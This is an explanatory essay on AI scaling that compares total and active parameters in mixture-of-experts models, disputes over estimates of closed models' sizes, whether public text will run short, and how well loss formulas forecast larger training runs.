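The "size" of a mixture-of-experts model can mean its number of active parameters or its total number of parameters. The active parameters determine the compute needed to train and run the model, but all the parameters take up memory and can store knowledge.

Raschka's *Percent Active Parameters per Token* lists both numbers for 94 open models. Some of the largest are below, with DeepSeek V3 for comparison.

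| Model | Date | Total parameters | Active parameters | Active share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | December 2024 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 5.5% |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 1 trillion | 32 billion | 3.2% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | April 2026 | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 3.1% |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 3.7% |
| LongCat-2.5 | November 2026 | 1.6 trillion | 48 billion | 3.0% |
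| Amazon Ergo | December 2026 | 1.1 trillion | 55 billion | 5.0% |

Meta's Llama 3.1, one of the largest open models of 2024, used all 405 billion of its parameters on every token. Kimi K3 has seven times as many parameters in total, but training it takes only about a quarter as much compute per token. Whether open models appear to have grown or shrunk therefore depends on whether one counts total parameters or only active ones, those used on each token.

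Hoffmann and colleagues fitted the Chinchilla rule to models that use all their parameters, so it does not settle whether to count total or active parameters in models that use only some of them. Counting only active parameters gives the right compute but ignores whatever the other parameters contribute. Training a model shaped like Kimi K3 with 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP would take about 800 trillion tokens, or 7,700 per active parameter. A developer with that much compute would probably increase the number of active parameters instead, so the open models of 2026 are a poor guide to how the largest runs divide compute between model size and data.

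### Model sizes since GPT-1

Frontier models grew quickly for five years. OpenAI's GPT-1 had 117 million parameters, and GPT-3, released two years later, had 175 billion. Erdil estimates that GPT-4, released in March 2023, had 1.8 trillion.

The leading models then became smaller. In December 2024, Erdil estimated that GPT-4o had about 200 billion parameters and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 400 billion. Neither company had published a figure, so he inferred the sizes from price and speed. OpenAI charged $60 per million output tokens for the original GPT-4 and $10 for GPT-4o, which produced 100 to 150 tokens per second. He modelled how cheaply and quickly rented Nvidia H200 chips could run scaled-down versions of GPT-4, and a model about an eighth of GPT-4's size best matched GPT-4o's price and speed. He thought the result could easily be off by a factor of two because it depends on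 OpenAI's profit margin.

Erdil gives several reasons for the change. Developers had switched from the 2020 rule to the 2022 rule, and that switch could shrink models only once. Demand had jumped after ChatGPT, which made cheap models more valuable. Models had begun to write long chains of reasoning before answering, so the cost of each token mattered more. Developers were also training small models on the output of large ones. In addition, they were using compute to generate training text, which increases the compute used to train a model without making the model larger.

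He did not expect models to keep shrinking. He gave an 80 percent chance that most models of the next generation, due in early 2025, would have more parameters than GPT-4, and a 60 percent chance that sizes would then grow less than tenfold over three years.

If compute grows fivefold a year, then under the Chinchilla rule model size should grow by a factor of √5, or about 2.2, each year. At that rate, model size would have increased 12-fold between GPT-4's release and April 2026, to about 22 trillion parameters. No published estimate for a model from that period is close to that size.

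### The dispute over GPT-5.5

Estimates of closed models' sizes have not improved much since then. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) tried to infer a model's size from what it knows. A model cannot work out the year a minor museum opened, so it must have stored the fact to know it. Other researchers have found that models store roughly 2 to 4 bits of facts per parameter. Li assembled 1,400 questions at seven levels of obscurity and tested 89 open models of known size. Their scores rose almost linearly with the logarithm of total parameters, which let Li convert a closed model's score into an estimate of its size. The first version of the paper put OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 9.7 trillion parameters and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at 5.3 trillion.

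Benjamin and Lawrence, in *Sanity-checking "Incompressible Knowledge Probes"*, reran Li's code and found that two problems had inflated these numbers. One was that the code raised negative scores to zero, although Li's paper stated that they stayed negative. Each wrong answer subtracted a point, so small models, which guess a lot, should have had negative scores on the harder levels. Raising these to zero lifted the smallest models' average score from about −0.39 to 0.05 but hardly changed the scores of large models. This flattened the line relating score to model size, so the same difference in score implied a larger difference in size. A model that scored ten points higher was estimated to be 4.8 times as large, compared with 2.3 times when negative scores were kept.

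The other problem was the questions, 131 of which Benjamin and Lawrence flagged as ambiguous or wrong. For one question about which country Cape Simpson is in, the only accepted answer was Greenland, though Alaska and Antarctica each have a Cape Simpson too. After both corrections, the estimate for GPT-5.5 fell to about 1.5 trillion parameters. Benjamin and Lawrence warn against treating that as the model's true size, and they think such a large change shows that the method is not yet reliable for closed models.

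Li has since revised the paper. The new version does not penalise wrong answers, leaves out 89 questions and uses 93 open models. It estimates that GPT-5.5 has 4.7 trillion parameters, with a 90 percent interval of 1.5 to 15.1 trillion, so the estimate from Benjamin and Lawrence is at the bottom of the range. Only two of the open models used to fit the line have more than about 1 trillion parameters, as the leading closed models probably do.

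The new scoring also lowers the size estimates of models that refuse more often, because a refusal earns no credit even when the model could have answered correctly. Li's estimate is about 1.3 trillion parameters for Claude Opus 4.6 without extended reasoning and 236 billion for Opus 4.8. Li attributes the drop to more frequent refusals, not to a smaller model.

The two methods can be roughly checked against each other on older models. On Li's revised line, GPT-4's score on the knowledge test corresponds to about 620 billion parameters and GPT-4o's to about 390 billion, a ratio of about 1.6. Erdil estimates 1.8 trillion and 200 billion, a ratio of nine, so at least one of the methods must be badly wrong about these two models.

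Some of Li's findings held up in the re-analysis. Knowledge of obscure facts rises steadily with model size, and among open models of a given size it was no greater in 2026 than in 2023. Total parameters also predict this knowledge better than active ones, though Benjamin and Lawrence think the difference is smaller than it looks, because most of the models tested have similar numbers of active parameters.

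A range of 1.5 to 15 trillion parameters is about as precise an estimate of GPT-5.5's size as the evidence supports. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether it is larger than GPT-4, and Erdil's 80 percent forecast remains unsettled for the leading closed models. Public databases have similar limits. In Our World in Data's *Notable AI models*, which republishes Epoch AI's data, each model has a single confidence grade, set by the least certain of its compute, parameters and dataset size. Even the best grade allows for an error of a factor of three.

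### The billion-dollar run at 20 and 200 tokens per parameter

The table shows several ways to split the billion-dollar run's 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP between model size and training data. For mixture-of-experts models, the parameter figures count only active parameters.

| Rule | Parameters | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 rule | about 70 trillion | about 1.2 trillion |
| 4 tokens per parameter | 4.6 trillion | 18 trillion |
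| 20 tokens per parameter | 2.0 trillion | 41 trillion |
| 40 tokens per parameter | 1.4 trillion | 58 trillion |
| 200 tokens per parameter | 0.65 trillion | 129 trillion |

The first row is mainly of historical interest. Kaplan and colleagues expected their formulas to break down by about 10²⁴ FLOP, because the predicted loss would by then be lower than a model could reach with so little training data.

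With compute fixed, going from 20 to 200 tokens per parameter divides the model's size by √10, or about 3.2, and multiplies the data by the same factor. The smaller model costs less than a third as much to run, but its loss is slightly higher. To match the loss of the 2-trillion-parameter model while keeping the ratio at 200, a developer would need about 1.75 times the compute, according to the corrected Chinchilla formula. Training would then cost $1.75 billion instead of $1 billion, and the model would have about 850 billion parameters. The extra compute needed is probably larger in practice, given what Sardana and colleagues found about very long training.

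If each operation cost the same in inference as in training, the smaller model's lower running costs would repay the extra $750 million after it had processed about 160 trillion tokens. In practice it would break even sooner, because chips usually achieve lower utilisation in inference, so each operation costs more. A developer that expects heavy use would lean towards the smaller model, while one training a model mainly to generate data for other models might stay closer to 20 tokens per parameter.

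A mixture-of-experts design would leave the token counts in the table unchanged but make the model's total size much larger. A model with 650 billion active parameters would have more than 17 trillion parameters in total if its active share were 3.7 percent, as in Kimi K3, and 6.5 trillion if it were 10 percent. Forecasts of model size from the same billion dollars can therefore range from under 1 trillion to well over 10 trillion parameters, depending on the ratio, the design and whether the forecaster counts total or active parameters.

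## Checking whether there is enough training data

At 20 tokens per parameter, the billion-dollar run needs 41 trillion tokens. Text is harder to buy than chips. When AI companies spend more on chips, manufacturers eventually build more factories, but most training text comes from people who wrote web pages, posts and articles for their own reasons, and a developer's bigger budget won't lead them to write more. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) puts the growth of web text at 3 percent a year, compared with fourfold growth in the compute used for pre-training.

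In *Will we run out of data?* (2024), Villalobos, Ho and colleagues note that leading developers spend far more on compute than on data, and expect this to reverse if data runs short. But more money would not buy much ordinary text. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that 10 million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours a day would write 70 trillion words in a year. That is about twice what the billion-dollar run needs, but the wages would cost hundreds of billions of dollars, so paying people to write makes sense only for small amounts of specialised text.

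### How large the datasets have become

Epoch AI estimates that the datasets used to train language models have been growing 3.7-fold a year. The table lists some of the larger ones. The 2026 figures come from the developers' own reports: *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026), *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) and Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026).

| Model | Date | Training tokens | Tokens per active parameter |
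|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | March 2022 | 1.4 trillion | 20 |
| Llama 3 70B | April 2024 | 15 trillion | 210 |
| DeepSeek V3 | December 2024 | 15 trillion | 400 |
| Qwen3-235B | April 2025 | 36 trillion | 1,600 |
| GLM-4.5 | August 2025 | 23 trillion | 720 |
| Trinity Large | February 2026 | 17 trillion | 1,300 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | April 2026 | 33 trillion | 670 |
| MAI-Thinking-1 | June 2026 | 34 trillion | 970 |

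Training datasets grew 26-fold in the three years between Chinchilla and Qwen3, but the published ones have not grown since. If the largest had grown 3.7-fold a year since then, it would have reached about 170 trillion tokens by June 2026. The lack of growth is weak evidence that text is running out, because the developers who publish their token counts train fairly small models. DeepSeek V4-Pro, for example, took about 10²⁵ FLOP to train, a fiftieth of the compute used in the billion-dollar run. Epoch AI lists one much larger dataset, of 150 trillion tokens for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, but that number appears to be calculated from an estimate of the model's compute.

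Token counts also don't show how much distinct text a developer has. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) describes a main training phase of about 23 trillion tokens. To reach that total, the developers repeated the best web text and the machine-written text several times rather than include a large pool of medium-quality pages.

### How much public text there is

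Villalobos and colleagues started from the size of Google's index, which they estimated at about 250 billion web pages. Judging by Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, an average page has about 7,000 bytes of plain text. A token takes up about 4 bytes, so the index holds roughly 440 trillion tokens. When they allowed for the uncertainty in each number, they got a median of 510 trillion and a range of 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.

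Villalobos and colleagues then adjusted the stock for quality and repetition. Much of the text on the web is too poor to train on, and studies of filtering suggested that developers could use between 10 and 40 percent of it without losing much performance. Developers can also train on the same text more than once, which Villalobos and colleagues treated as multiplying the stock by up to five. For example, keeping 20 percent of 510 trillion tokens and counting it three times gives about 300 trillion. They settled on that estimate, with a 90 percent interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion, although the charts in the full paper mark a stock closer to 400 trillion.

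The 300 trillion tokens already include repetition, so a forecaster who multiplies that figure by several passes counts the repetition twice. The distinct, usable text is about 100 trillion tokens.

Villalobos and colleagues estimated that a training run would use the whole stock by 2028 (median), with an 80 percent interval of 2026 to 2032. The date would move up to 2027 if developers trained on five times the recommended number of tokens per parameter.

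Their first attempt, in 2022, predicted that high-quality text would run out by 2024. They counted only about 10 trillion tokens as high quality, roughly half of them from books, papers and other curated sources. Researchers then found that carefully filtered web pages could train models better than curated text, which raised the estimate of the stock fivefold. They also found that repeating data did little harm, which raised it another two to five times. The size of the stock therefore depends partly on what developers know how to use, and it could grow again if they learn to use more.

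The forecast's first year is nearly over. Villalobos and colleagues put the largest datasets of 2024 at about 10 trillion tokens and found that dataset size had been growing 2.4-fold a year. At that rate, the largest would reach about 90 trillion tokens by the end of 2026. The largest dataset in the table is less than half that size. The companies with the most compute don't publish the sizes of their datasets, so outsiders can't tell whether any developer is close to the limit.

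### When the billion-dollar run's successors reach the limit

The run's 41 trillion tokens are about a seventh of the estimated stock. However, the ratio of 20 tokens per parameter comes from dense models, which use all their parameters on every token, and sparse (mixture-of-experts) models seem to need more text. *Slowdown After 2028* reports that a compute-optimal model that uses an eighth of its experts on each token needs about three times as many tokens per active parameter as a dense model, and one that uses a thirty-second needs about six times as many. The essay cites measurements from January 2025, apparently those in *Parameters vs FLOPs* (2025).

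Two later papers support this. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) found that, at every level of compute tested, sparser models should have fewer active parameters and train on more tokens. Microsoft AI, whose model uses 8 of 512 experts at a time, places the compute-optimal range at 100 to 200 tokens per active parameter, which includes 120, or six times 20.

For a ratio of r tokens per active parameter, the number of training tokens is

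D = √(C × r ÷ 6)

With C at 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and r at 120, D is 100 trillion tokens and the model has about 830 billion active parameters. Making r six times as high with the same compute multiplies the data needed by only √6, or about 2.4, because the model also gets smaller.

If compute grows fivefold a year and the ratio stays fixed, the number of tokens and model size each grow 2.2-fold a year. The table shows how long each kind of model would take to use up the stock, for the middle and both ends of the estimated range.

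| Stock of text | Ordinary model, starting at 41 trillion | Sparse model, starting at 100 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| 100 trillion | 1.1 years | already there |
| 300 trillion | 2.5 years | 1.4 years |
| 1,000 trillion | 4.0 years | 2.9 years |

The calendar dates depend on the starting point. If the largest runs have grown fivefold a year since Grok 4, a run of the same size from July 2025, ordinary models would need 300 trillion tokens around the start of 2028 and sparse models at about the end of 2026. A developer only now training its first run of this size would need that much in mid-2029 for ordinary models and in spring 2028 for sparse ones.

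*Slowdown After 2028* is more pessimistic. It doubles the starting ratio to 40 tokens per parameter, which Meta measured for its largest Llama 3 model, and so assumes a sparse model needs 240 tokens per parameter. A run of 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP would then need 400 trillion tokens, more than all the unfiltered text in Common Crawl. The essay estimates that text at about 240 trillion tokens, while Villalobos and colleagues estimate 130 trillion.

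These amounts of text make the best use of the compute, but a developer can train with less. The billion-dollar run could use 41 trillion tokens to train a model with 2 trillion active parameters. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that making models larger while holding the data at 300 trillion tokens could deliver gains equivalent to up to 100 times more compute before progress levelled off. Those models would be expensive to run, and developers have so far trained smaller models on more text instead. At DeepSeek V4-Pro's ratio of tokens to active parameters, the billion-dollar run would use about 240 trillion tokens.

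### Training on the same text again

The main evidence on repeating training data comes from *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), for which Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues trained more than 400 models with up to 9 billion parameters. They trained one 8.7-billion-parameter model on 178 billion different tokens and another of the same size on four passes over 44 billion tokens. The second model's loss was only 0.5 percent higher.

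They summarised their results in a formula for effective data, meaning the amount of fresh text that would be equally useful:

D′ = U + U × 15 × (1 − e^(−R ÷ 15))

Here U is the number of different tokens and R is the number of repeats after the first pass. Four passes over a text are as useful as one pass over 3.7 times as much new text, and sixteen passes are as useful as one pass over about 10.5 times as much. The equivalent amount never exceeds 16 times the original, however many passes the developer makes.

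The formula doesn't allow for repetition doing harm. Muennighoff and colleagues saw loss rise in some runs with many passes, but they expected better settings to prevent it. Kim and colleagues tested this with just 200 million tokens of web text. With ordinary settings, both more passes and larger models eventually made the loss worse, because the models were memorising their training text. When the researchers raised weight decay, a setting that pulls the parameters towards zero during training, to about 30 times its usual strength, loss kept falling as models grew.

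Kim and colleagues got a further gain by training several models separately and averaging their predictions. They estimate that with unlimited compute, the combined method would need 5.17 times less data than the standard one. The best group they trained, five models with 1.4 billion parameters each, needed 3.75 times less. Training those five took very roughly ten thousand times the compute that the 20-to-1 rule implies for 200 million tokens. The method therefore suits a developer with far more compute than text, and a developer spending $1 billion to train on 41 trillion tokens is far from that position. The experiments also used at most 1.6 billion tokens, about 25,000 times fewer than the $1 billion run.

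Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measured the value of repeats by comparing each run with models of the same size that saw only fresh text. In a second pass, a token was worth 0.87 to 1.02 of a fresh one. The average value of repeated tokens fell to half after

2.7 × (D ÷ N)^0.24

passes, which is about 5.5 passes at 20 tokens per parameter and 8.5 at 120. In the formula from Muennighoff and colleagues, repeated tokens are still worth 63 percent of fresh ones on average after 16 passes. If the newer result is right, the 300 trillion estimate is a little generous at its upper end. At 5.5 passes, the text is worth about 3.3 times its original amount, compared with 4.9 times under the older formula.

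Chai and Xiong also found that, for a fixed amount of text, the best number of passes fell as models got larger, from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to 4 for one with 2 billion. The models in their main experiment had at most 361 million parameters, and none were sparse, so applying the figure of 8.5 passes to a frontier model is a guess.

A commenter on *Slowdown After 2028* suggests that very large datasets already contain the same ideas many times in different words, so repeating them might help less than repeating a small one. None of these experiments used enough text to rule that out.

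### Text written by models

AI companies can generate almost any amount of text. OpenAI's models were reportedly generating 100 billion words a day in 2024, or 36.5 trillion a year. Whether such text is useful for training depends on how developers generate and select it.

Training on model output can go wrong because a model's text is less varied than the text it learned from. Suppose one document in a thousand mentions a certain fact. A random sample of 1,000 documents has a 37 percent chance of leaving the fact out, and a model trained only on that sample cannot learn it. If that model then writes all the training text for the next one, later models cannot learn the fact either. Other rare facts and phrasings disappear the same way. Villalobos and colleagues cite studies in which repeated rounds of such training made the output increasingly uniform and unrealistic. The damage was smaller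 when the training text was more diverse or when researchers mixed in human writing.

Kim and colleagues used a 300-million-parameter model to generate new text, then trained a fresh model of the same size on a mix of that text and the original human text. The new model had a lower loss than the one that generated the text. When eight models together generated the text, the new model kept 83 percent of the benefit of using all eight and took an eighth of the compute to run.

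Synthetic text is also safer when something can check it. A program can run generated code or verify a proof, then discard the failures. AlphaGeometry, a system for solving geometry problems, learned entirely from synthetic examples. Ordinary prose can't be checked this way, but synthetic text about a particular subject can still help a model with that subject. According to *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), adding synthetic legal text to the training of a smaller Nvidia model raised its average score on a set of legal tests from 64.6 to 74.7.

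Developers now disagree about how much synthetic text to use. More than 8 trillion of the 17 trillion tokens for Trinity Large were synthetic. Microsoft AI used no synthetic text in pre-training and tried to remove AI-written pages from its web data, arguing that abilities copied from other models are harder to steer and less robust. Its model is competitive with others of its size, so synthetic text is not yet necessary for a dataset of about 30 trillion tokens. Neither case shows whether synthetic text could supply most of a 300-trillion-token dataset.

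### Code, images, video and private text

Muennighoff and colleagues found that mixing Python code into English text could double the effective amount of data, even when they tested the model only on natural language. But new code is scarce too. Nvidia's latest collection of new code from the code-sharing site GitHub has 173 billion tokens, or 0.4 percent of what the billion-dollar run needs.

Images and video are more plentiful. Villalobos and colleagues estimated that the web has about 300 trillion tokens of images and 1,350 trillion of video, counting each image or second of video as 30 tokens. They concluded that this would not prevent a shortage, since a few more years of growth would use it up. It is also unclear how much a second of video teaches a model about writing or reasoning.

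Some developers already train on large amounts of images, sound and video. *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs* reports that Moonshot made Kimi K2.5 by training Kimi K2 on about 15 trillion more tokens of mixed images and text, roughly doubling its total training tokens. According to the *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (2026), the main multimodal stage for Alibaba's Qwen3.5-Omni used about 4 trillion tokens, less than a quarter of them text. For a later model, described in *Qwen3.8-Omni* (2026), the same stage used 2.5 trillion tokens, over 40 percent of them text. The developers built each of these models from one that had already learned language from text, so the images, sound and video supplemented the text data.

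Private text is the largest untouched source. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that social media and messaging apps each hold about 1,000 trillion tokens. Adding both to the indexed web would delay a shortage by only about a year and a half, because demand for data grows so fast. Competing companies own these collections, and using private messages would violate people's privacy and probably bring lawsuits. Licensing books, news and academic papers is easier, and Microsoft AI did so for its model, but these sources are small compared with the web.

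### What a shortage would look like from outside

The first signs of a shortage will probably appear in technical reports. A developer short of text would make more passes over its best sources, loosen its quality filters or rely more on synthetic text. It would also use more of any increase in compute to add parameters, so the number of training tokens per active parameter would fall. This ratio ranges from 210 to 1,600 for the table's models from 2024 onwards, so their developers could train much larger models on the text they already have.

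A data shortage would also make each increase in compute less useful. In the formula from Muennighoff and colleagues, doubling the number of passes over the same data from four to eight raises effective data by 77 percent, while doubling it from 16 to 32 raises effective data by only 35 percent. An outsider would see larger training runs producing smaller improvements. That could have other causes, such as a failed training method, so it would be evidence of a data shortage only alongside signs of heavy repetition.

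Finally, developers would move compute from pre-training to other stages, such as reinforcement learning, or to training on video. They might do this even without a shortage of text, if it were a better use of chips. The price of text would help show whether there was a shortage, since a developer with enough text would have little reason to pay much more for licences.

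## Predicting how far more compute lowers a model's error

The link from a model's size and training data to its loss is the best tested of the uncertain ones in the chain. Researchers can run experiments on it, and a few teams have forecast a large model's loss before it finished training.

### How a scaling experiment works

Marin, a project that develops language models in the open, ran a scaling experiment called Delphi. Its researchers began with a recipe, a set of rules that turns any compute budget into a complete training set-up. Every model had the same basic design and was trained on the same mix of web pages, code and mathematical text. The learning rate varied between runs according to a fixed formula. The team then trained models of several sizes at each of a series of small budgets, starting at 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. One model had 6.7 billion parameters but was trained on only 7 billion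 tokens, far fewer than the rule of 20 tokens per parameter recommends. Runs like this show how quickly loss rises as the split between model size and training data moves away from the best one.

The team fitted a curve to the small runs and registered a forecast of the loss for a much larger run, with 25 billion parameters, 600 billion tokens and 10²³ FLOP. According to the web page for Marin's *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens* model, the larger run's final loss came within 0.2 percent of the forecast. The larger run used 300 times as much compute as the forecast.

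Because the researchers chose each model's compute and set everything else by the same rules, they can attribute the differences in loss to compute. Released models can't be compared this way, because newer ones usually have cleaner text and better training methods as well as more compute. Fitting a line through a chart of them would attribute all of the improvement to compute. Gopher and Chinchilla, for example, used about the same compute, yet Chinchilla was clearly better. Released models also divide text into tokens in different ways, so their losses per token are hard to compare. *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs* (2025) describes an especially careful design, with 85 models trained on each of three datasets and the same compute budgets for all three.

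Such an experiment measures the effect of compute under one training recipe, so a poor recipe gives misleading results. The long warm-up in the 2020 study, for example, made small models look worse than they were. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025), who proposed a more flexible loss formula called Farseer, warn that findings from small experiments often don't hold in full-scale training.

### The loss formula

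Hoffmann and colleagues summarised the more than 400 runs behind Chinchilla in one formula:

L = 1.69 + 406.4 ÷ N^0.34 + 410.7 ÷ D^0.28

The 1.69 is the floor, the loss that even a perfect predictor would have. Text is partly unpredictable. For example, nobody can be sure whether "she walked to the" continues with "station" or "beach". A loss of 1.69 corresponds to a typical probability of about 18 percent for the token that actually comes next.

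The term with N is the extra error from limited size, because a model with N parameters cannot represent every pattern in language even with perfect training. Doubling N cuts this term by 21 percent. The term with D is the extra error from training on limited text for a limited number of steps, and doubling D cuts it by 18 percent. For Gopher, the size term is 0.05 and the data term is 0.25, so most of its avoidable error came from too little data. For Chinchilla, the terms are 0.08 and 0.16.

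The billion-dollar run, with 2 trillion parameters and 41 trillion tokens, has a predicted loss of

1.69 + 0.027 + 0.063 = 1.78

With ten times the compute, the model would have about 6.5 trillion parameters and 129 trillion tokens, and the prediction is

1.69 + 0.018 + 0.046 = 1.75

The extra $9 billion lowers total loss by 1.5 percent. The part of the loss above the floor, the only part that training can reduce, falls by 29 percent, from 0.090 to 0.064. Both percentages describe the same improvement, so a forecaster who quotes only one can make scaling look nearly useless or very effective.

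When a developer splits compute well between model size and training data, the reducible part of the error is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.154. Halving that part therefore takes 2^(1 ÷ 0.154), or about 90, times as much compute. If compute grows fivefold a year, that increase takes about 2.8 years.

### Different data, different constants

The constants in the formula are uncertain. Besiroglu and colleagues got different values when they corrected the fit, and Muennighoff and colleagues got another set for C4, a public collection of web text. The table shows the formula's predictions with all three sets of constants for the billion-dollar run and for a run ten times as large.

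| Fit | Floor | Loss at 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | Loss at 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP | Fall in the reducible part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.69 | 1.78 | 1.75 | 29% |
| Corrected | 1.82 | 1.86 | 1.85 | 34% |
| C4 text | 1.87 | 1.92 | 1.90 | 33% |

The corrected floor is higher than the loss the original formula predicts for the billion-dollar run. The fits differ in predicted loss by several times the effect of a tenfold increase in compute, though part of the gap for C4 comes from its different text. They are much closer on the relative gain, with tenfold more compute removing roughly a third of the reducible loss. A forecaster can use the published constants to estimate that gain, but a developer who needs the actual loss has to fit the formula to its own data.

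Leaving out the floor distorts predictions more. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) surveys published results and finds that nearly all studies without a floor term report an exponent of about 0.05. With that exponent, ten times the compute appears to cut total loss by 11 percent. Extended to 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the 2020 formula, which has no floor term, gives a loss of 1.22, below every floor in the table. The 2020 study used different text, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

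The same mistake shows up at much smaller scales. *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (2026) examines how well Pythia, a family of open models, predicts the last word of a passage. A curve without a floor, fitted to the smaller models, underestimated the 12-billion-parameter model's loss by 0.50. Adding a floor cut the average error for the larger models from 22 percent to 6 percent for one version of Pythia, and to 10 percent for the other.

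### How well forecasts have held up

The best-known forecast is OpenAI's prediction of GPT-4's final loss on company code that was not in the training data. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how OpenAI fitted a curve that levels off at a minimum loss, using models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. OpenAI made the prediction shortly after GPT-4's training run began, without looking at its early results, and described it as highly accurate.

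A newer method predicts the loss throughout training, not only at the end. Bu, Han and colleagues (2026) found in *Universal scaling law* that loss curves have nearly the same shape after rescaling if the models are trained on the same number of tokens per parameter and the learning rate follows a suitable rule. They used models with 1.2 billion to 4.2 billion parameters to predict the loss curve of a 7-billion-parameter model, and the prediction was within 0.5 percent throughout training.

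The approach also works outside language. In *Predict before you train* (2026), physicists fitted a curve to small models of particle collisions, then trained five larger ones with up to 113 times the compute. The curve's predictions were off by 0.26 percent on average and 0.66 percent at most, although the data were not enough to determine the floor. *InfoLaw* (2026) extends the approach to account for text quality and repetition. Its formula predicted the loss of models with up to 7 billion parameters, including some trained on new mixtures of text, with an average error of 0.15 percent and a maximum of 0.96 percent.

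The formula has done less well in some tests. In *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System*, Li and Maddison (2026) fitted it to only some of Hoffmann and colleagues' runs, those that used less compute. Its predictions for runs with 50 times the compute were noticeably worse than its fit to the full set. Li and Maddison propose an alternative that imitates the training process and accounts for how much text the model handles at each step. It did better across compute gaps of up to 1,000 times, but their largest models had only 2 billion parameters.

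Very small models are a poor basis for forecasting the error of larger ones, at least when the training runs repeat their data heavily. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) fitted a curve to models with 14 million and 30 million parameters. The curve was typically off by about 5 percent on those models and 8 percent on models with 60 million to 600 million parameters.

Marin also registered a forecast loss of 2.252 for a mixture-of-experts model with 129 billion parameters, 16 billion of them active. *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run* (Liang, 2026) reports that the run achieved a lower loss, so the forecast was too high.

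Most of these errors look small partly because the floor makes up most of the loss. For the billion-dollar run, a 1 percent error is 0.018, about two thirds of the reduction in loss that ten times the compute would bring. A 0.2 percent error in loss is like misjudging the compute budget by 30 percent, and a 1 percent error is like misjudging it by a factor of three or four.

### Extrapolating further

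Hoffmann and colleagues compared models of different sizes at compute budgets of up to 3 × 10²¹ FLOP. The billion-dollar run uses about 170,000 times that much compute, while the best forecasts with published errors extrapolate across gaps of 100 to 300 times.

*Foundations of the Scaling Law* (Zhao and Ren, 2026) explains that an error in the exponent compounds with every tenfold increase in scale, so longer extrapolations magnify it. If the exponent is wrong by 0.02, the predicted reducible loss is off by 12 percent after a 300-fold extrapolation and by 27 percent after a 170,000-fold one. Uncertainty about the floor makes this worse, because a higher floor with a steeper slope can fit the small runs about as well as a lower floor with a gentler one. The original and corrected Chinchilla fits differ in this way.

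The curve may also bend. Hoffmann and colleagues drew separate lines through the small, middle and large runs and got a different prediction from each. Schram, Hiller and colleagues (2025) make the same point in *Zero-Shot Performance Prediction for Probabilistic Scaling Laws* and propose estimating the curve many times from simulated runs to give a forecast a range. *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* reports that, on the Chinchilla data, a fit that allowed for bending had an average error of 0.79 percent for models above 4 billion parameters, compared with 1.34 percent for a plain power law.

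No physical principle guarantees that the formula will keep working. Lavie, Levi and Kahn (2026) caution in *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* that scaling "laws" lack the centuries of precise evidence behind the laws of physics. The exponents can change with how researchers prepare the data, and the power-law form may partly result from trying too few alternative formulas when fitting the data.

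A developer can reduce the risk by extrapolating in shorter steps. If the billion-dollar run used 300 times as much compute as the largest test model, that test model would need about 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP and cost about $3 million. Outsiders who have only published constants must extrapolate much further.

### Why loss follows a power law

Simple statistical arguments suggest that one reducible term should shrink in proportion to 1/√N and the other in proportion to 1/√D, giving exponents of 0.5. The measured exponents are well below that, and theorists have been trying to explain why.

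Many explanations of scaling laws start from the data. Word frequencies follow Zipf's law, under which a few words are very common and a great many are rare. *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis* (2025) uses a series of theorems to derive a scaling law from this pattern, under certain assumptions about text.

Zhao and Ren set out a simple version of the idea. Suppose language consists of patterns ranked from common to rare, and a model learns each pattern the first time it sees it. The pattern at rank r appears with a frequency proportional to r^−ζ, and not knowing it adds an error proportional to r^−β. The error left after D examples is then proportional to

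D^(−(β − 1) ÷ ζ)

With β = 1.5 and ζ = 1.8, the exponent is 0.28, as in the Chinchilla formula. Ten times the data reveals 3.6 times as many patterns, but the new ones are rarer and matter less, so the remaining error falls by only 47 percent.

Another explanation is that a model in effect divides the space of possible inputs into small cells and learns an approximate answer for each. Halving the width of the cells takes four times as many cells if inputs vary in two independent ways, and 1,024 times as many if they vary in ten. So if inputs vary in many independent ways, even a large increase in parameters makes the cells only slightly narrower.

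Both explanations produce the right kind of curve, but a theorist can choose β, ζ or the number of dimensions to match almost any exponent. A stricter test is to predict the exponent from measurements of the text. In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) write that no earlier theory could do this for a modern language model trained on real text. They measured how fast the correlation between two tokens fades with the distance between them, and how fast uncertainty about the next token falls as the model sees more context. These two measurements predicted the data exponent, with no adjustable constants, for models trained on short stories and on Wikipedia articles. Both datasets are tiny by current standards, and the theory applies only when data is the limit.

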